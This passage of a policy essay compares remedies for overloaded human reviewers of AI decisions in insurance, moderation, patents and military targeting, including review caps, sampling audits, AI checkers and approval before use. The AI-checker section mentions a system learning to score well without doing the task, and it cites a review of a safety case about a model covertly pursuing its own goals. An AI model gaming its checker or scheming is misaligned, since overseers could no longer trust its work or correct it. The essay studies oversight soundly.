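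Naito answers that the right to submit something does not include a right to have it processed at once. Hospitals treat the most urgent patients first, and traffic signals delay cars without banning them. He adds that an applicant whose file gets only a nominal review has not received the examination that the office exists to provide. He would also give each submission its legal date when it arrives, so that an inventor does not lose priority to a rival while waiting.

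An early date does not help a patient in pain. Naito proposes priority lanes for urgent matters, assigned by type of case so that nobody has to judge the content first. In medicine, urgency usually depends on the content of the case, so the surgeon would have to declare it, and a surgeon facing a long queue has a strong incentive to call the case urgent.

Limits have greater drawbacks if demand keeps growing. In the median run of Naito's simulation, 82 percent of the work was beyond reviewers' capacity by year ten under hiring alone, 63 percent with a limit on submissions, and 50 percent with his full design. The excess gets a nominal review or none under hiring alone, while with limits it waits or is turned away. Naito thinks an institution should adopt his design only if the harm it avoids outweighs these drawbacks, and he does not claim that it does in any particular field.

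### A military that slows down

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) states the military objection to limits bluntly. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes it as calling military AI a race in which "speed wins" and accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that a system does what the people in charge of it intend. The strategy requires monthly demonstrations of progress on its main projects. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* includes the complaint that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts technology rather than how reliable that technology is.

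The quoted passage is mostly about how quickly the military learns and adopts AI. An army could install new software every month and still give its officers ten minutes per target. But the strategy also covers the use of AI in carrying out strikes, and a commander who believes speed wins will probably not welcome a minimum review time.

A minimum review time would hinder some strikes more than others. If ten teams split 1,000 targets, an extra 75 seconds per target adds about two hours, and an extra ten minutes adds nearly 17. Either delay could let a missile launcher escape but would make little difference for an airfield.

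The school in Minab was also a fixed site. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that 175 people were killed, most of them schoolgirls. It cites a New York Times report that a preliminary investigation blamed outdated intelligence. The school had been separated from a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base in 2016, had an active website and appeared on Google Maps. If that account is right, a few minutes of checking public sources might have prevented the strike, provided the reviewer thought to look.

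Some military writers argue that slowing down also has a military purpose. An essay on the British defence site Wavell Room notes that armed forces already use "tactical patience", deliberately waiting in order to see more, understand more and develop more options. It argues that AI won't automatically create time for this by speeding up the earlier steps, because those steps also involve judgments that benefit from patience. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that faster targeting decisions also let mistakes spread faster.

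None of this helps against an incoming missile, because a reviewer may have only seconds. A limit would have to exempt such cases, and commanders would be tempted to describe ordinary targets as urgent. A single minimum review time for all targets is therefore unworkable, but this objection is a poor argument against a minimum for buildings that planners choose in advance.

### Limits on adverse decisions only

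An insurer could approve requests as fast as it liked and fully review every refusal. In the example of 1,000 requests, only the 130 patients facing refusal would then wait the extra five days, for a total of 650 days instead of 5,000. That would be about 19 days of waiting for each wrongful refusal prevented, instead of 143.

This kind of limit also gives the insurer a reason to recommend fewer refusals. Suppose the 130 recommendations arrive every day, one clinician can review 36 of them, and the insurer must automatically approve the 94 she does not reach by the deadline. On average, 36 of those 94 patients meet the criteria and are spared a possible wrongful refusal, while the other 58 do not and get the treatment anyway. The insurer can pay for those 58 treatments, hire three more clinicians, or program the software to flag only the clearest cases.

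Without automatic approval at the deadline, the limit could harm the patients it is meant to protect, because the insurer could leave files unreviewed, and a patient who waits three months has in practice been refused. But automatic approval can be expensive, and it exposes some patients to unnecessary operations. The insurer might also respond by raising premiums or covering less, and reviewers could not correct either change.

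In content moderation, it is often unclear which decision is the adverse one, because removing a post harms its author and leaving a threat online harms the person threatened. A limit that slowed only removals would favour authors over victims. Hiding suspected threats until a moderator decides would avoid part of this problem.

For patents, approval is often the harmful decision, because a wrongly granted patent restricts everyone except its owner. A rule that slowed only refusals would lead to more wrongly granted patents, since hurried examiners already lean towards granting.

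In targeting, a limit on adverse decisions would slow the approval of strikes but still let officers dismiss targets quickly. This favors civilians, but a mistaken dismissal could endanger the army's own soldiers, so an army would probably want at least a sample of dismissals checked too.

### More reviewers, or fewer cases for them

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest alternative where the number of cases is stable. Naito himself concludes that limits on volume are unnecessary in fields that grow by less than about 5 percent a year. An insurer with a steady membership may meet that condition, as long as doctors do not start using AI to send far more requests. Hiring alone cannot fix a rule that rewards speed, because a manager can give the new reviewers the same quota.

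Institutions can also send people only the cases where human review is most useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people do not have to review every action, and that it is better to restrict what can happen without further authorisation and direct attention to the decisions with greater potential impact. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and would send people anything irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or uncertain.

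Whether reviewing only the doubtful cases catches more errors than a quick look at every case depends on how accurately the software flags its own errors. Suppose it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and the reviewers have 2,000 minutes. They catch 40 percent of the errors in cases they review for two minutes and 80 percent in cases they review for ten. If they spend two minutes on every case, they catch 40 errors. If they instead spend ten minutes on each of 200 flagged cases, and those cases contain 70 of the errors, they catch 56. If the software flags cases no better than chance, the 200 cases contain only about 20 errors and the reviewers catch 16. The two methods catch the same number when the flagged cases contain half of the errors.

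A filter based on uncertainty always lets confident mistakes through. Software working from an outdated database would have no basis for marking a former military building as doubtful. The filter must therefore also account for possible harm, and a person should review every proposed strike, however confident the software is.

### AI that checks AI

A second AI system can check every case without getting tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The main weakness is that the two systems may make the same mistakes. If the first system makes 100 errors and an independent checker catches 90 percent of them, ten remain. If a shared flaw hides half of the errors from the checker, 55 remain, made up of the 50 hidden errors and five of the others.

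Reid and colleagues warn of such correlated errors when language models judge the work of AI agents. They add that a system trained on the checker's scores may learn to score well without doing the task properly. A checker from another company would help with some shared flaws, but not if both systems rely on the same incomplete file.

Naito objects that somebody then has to verify the checker. He argues that where a person is accountable, approval based on an unverified checker certifies something that nobody has reviewed. This is a good argument against trusting a checker blindly, but it does not show that a person must repeat every check. Doctors rely on blood tests whose error rates laboratories have measured, without rerunning each test. An institution could likewise measure a checker's error rate on a random sample of cases, but would have to repeat the measurement whenever the software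 or the cases changed.

### What thirty random cases can reveal

In a sampling audit, independent reviewers thoroughly re-examine a random selection of finished decisions. If a fraction p of all decisions is wrong, and the auditors recognise every error they see, the chance that n cases reveal at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With an error rate of 10 percent and 30 cases, this is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent.

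| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that 30 cases reveal an error | Chance that 300 cases reveal an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 79% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

If the auditors recognise only 60 percent of the errors, the 96 percent falls to 84 percent. They should therefore review each file without seeing the original decision, which could influence them.

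The number of cases the auditors need to sample barely depends on how many decisions the institution makes. At an hour each, a sample of 30 cases takes 30 hours to review whether the insurer issued 10,000 refusals or a million. Sampling is therefore the only form of human review discussed here that does not fall behind when volume grows.

A sample of 30 cases can show a problem, but it gives only a rough idea of how common the errors are. Three errors in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 27 percent. Measuring a 10 percent rate to within two points either way would take about 860 cases.

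Sampling also does not directly help people whose cases are not in the sample. If 10 percent of an insurer's 10,000 refusals are wrong, an audit of 30 files would find about three of the 1,000 wrongly refused patients. The other 997 would benefit only if the result forced the insurer to reopen the whole batch. Unpaid bills and removed posts can be reopened in this way, but after a military strike an audit can only improve later decisions.

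### Seeded errors and stronger appeals

Institutions can also test the reviewers themselves by seeding the queue with known errors, whereas a sampling audit tests their decisions. Reid and colleagues suggest using known failures and past near misses. For past cases, the institution first works out the right answer with ample time, then compares it with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The difference shows how many errors of that kind they miss under pressure. An institution can use this result to decide where to set a limit, or to show that it does not need one. However, a good score is evidence only about the kinds of error the institution planted.

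Appeals can correct individual decisions, and they cost the institution nothing when nobody complains. That is also their weakness. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 test, 7 percent of patients appeal, as in the Hertel Report's figures, and all of them win. The insurer keeps $350 in the other 93 percent of cases. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, each successful appeal would have to cost it about $4,650 on top of the bill:

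0.93 × 350 ÷ 0.07 = 4,650.

Few appeals systems impose anything like that. Regulators could instead make appeals easier, for example by letting patients start one with a single click. Or they could send every refusal to an outside reviewer automatically. Automatic appeals would reach the patients who give up, but the outside reviewers would face the same shortage of time.

### Making institutions justify the system first

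Green would put the burden of proof on the institution before it uses the software at all. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. The policies also give officials an excuse. In Detroit, for example, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

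Green's alternative has two stages. A government agency would first write a report explaining why the software is suitable for the decision and giving evidence that any human oversight works. The evidence would come from experiments, initially with ordinary people because they are quick to recruit, and then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring how people use the software once it is in place. In the second stage, the agency would publish the report and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

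An institution that had to show that its reviewers catch errors would have found it hard to introduce anything like PxDx. But an agency that writes its own justification has a reason to make it flattering. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a company's published argument that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The outside reviewers found substantial new problems, but the work took six people about four person-months in total. A national regulator could do a review of that size for a system that makes millions of decisions, though probably not for every system that local governments use.

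Approval before use can also go out of date. An agency might show that its staff catch 80 percent of errors at 36 cases a day, get approval, and then assign them 200 a day. Green's monitoring plan might reveal the change, but it would be simpler to make the approval valid only up to the workload the agency tested. The approval would then include a review-rate limit based on evidence from the agency's own staff. Green's proposal covers only government, so lawmakers would have to extend it to cover insurers and social media companies.

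### Matching the remedy to the decision

The choice depends mainly on whether somebody can undo a mistake once it comes to light.

| Kind of decision | Example | Most suitable remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, very many cases | Removing spam, refusing a small bill after treatment | Automatic decisions, random audits that can reopen whole batches, easy appeals |
| Reversible only for a while | Refusing surgery in advance | Full review of each refusal, a cap on cases per reviewer, seeded errors, automatic approval at the deadline |
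| Irreversible | Striking a building | Full review of each target, a limit on the number of strikes, seeded errors, testing before use |
| Too fast for any reviewer | Automated trading, missile defence | Rules approved in advance, a cap on actions, an automatic stop |

In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. No reviewer could have read orders arriving at almost 1,500 a second. A cap of 1,000 orders a minute would have limited the total to 45,000, about 1 percent of the number sent, even if nobody had noticed the fault during those 45 minutes.

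For most removed posts, random audits and appeals are a better use of money than a minimum review time, because the volume is enormous and a platform can restore posts. Audits and appeals come too late for military strikes, so an army with too many targets to examine each one properly can protect the people at risk only by striking fewer targets or taking longer.

### Enforcement in the three fields

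Enforcement is most promising in insurance. A law could invalidate a refusal and require the insurer to pay if the reviewer had not opened the patient's file or had exceeded her daily cap. Patients' lawyers would then have a reason to ask for the logs of reviewers' activity. Because the insurer controls the software that keeps these logs, regulators would need the right to inspect the software and copy the logs without notice. State regulators could not enforce such a law against most self-funded employer plans, which would need federal rules. CMS could presumably start sooner by writing a caseload limit into its contracts with the WISeR companies.

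For content moderation, the European Commission would need large platforms to add the time moderators spend on appeals to their regular reports. The reports would have to cover contractors outside the EU who decide on European users' posts, because otherwise a platform could keep to the limit in Dublin and send the hurried work to Nairobi. Regulators would also have to look at moderators' bonuses, because moderators paid per video will find ways around a daily cap. For ordinary removals, regulators could fine platforms when independent audits find too many mistakes, instead of setting time limits.

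Military limits are the hardest to enforce, since the review logs are secret and no outside regulator can demand them. Rival states cannot check each other's review times by satellite, the way they can check missile silos. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other conditions, the speed and scale of military AI systems are within "the cognitive capacities of users". The governments that matter most seem unlikely to agree to one. In 2025, 156 states supported a UN resolution on the dangers of AI and autonomy in weapons, but the United States, Israel and Russia voted against it and China abstained.

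A country could still bind its own forces. Its legislature could give security-cleared investigators access to the logs and require them to examine the review times after any strike that killed civilians. The targeting software could also hold back a fixed target until an officer had opened the underlying intelligence and a second officer had checked who was in the building. Commanders would need a way to override this in an emergency, and the software could record who did so and the reason they gave.
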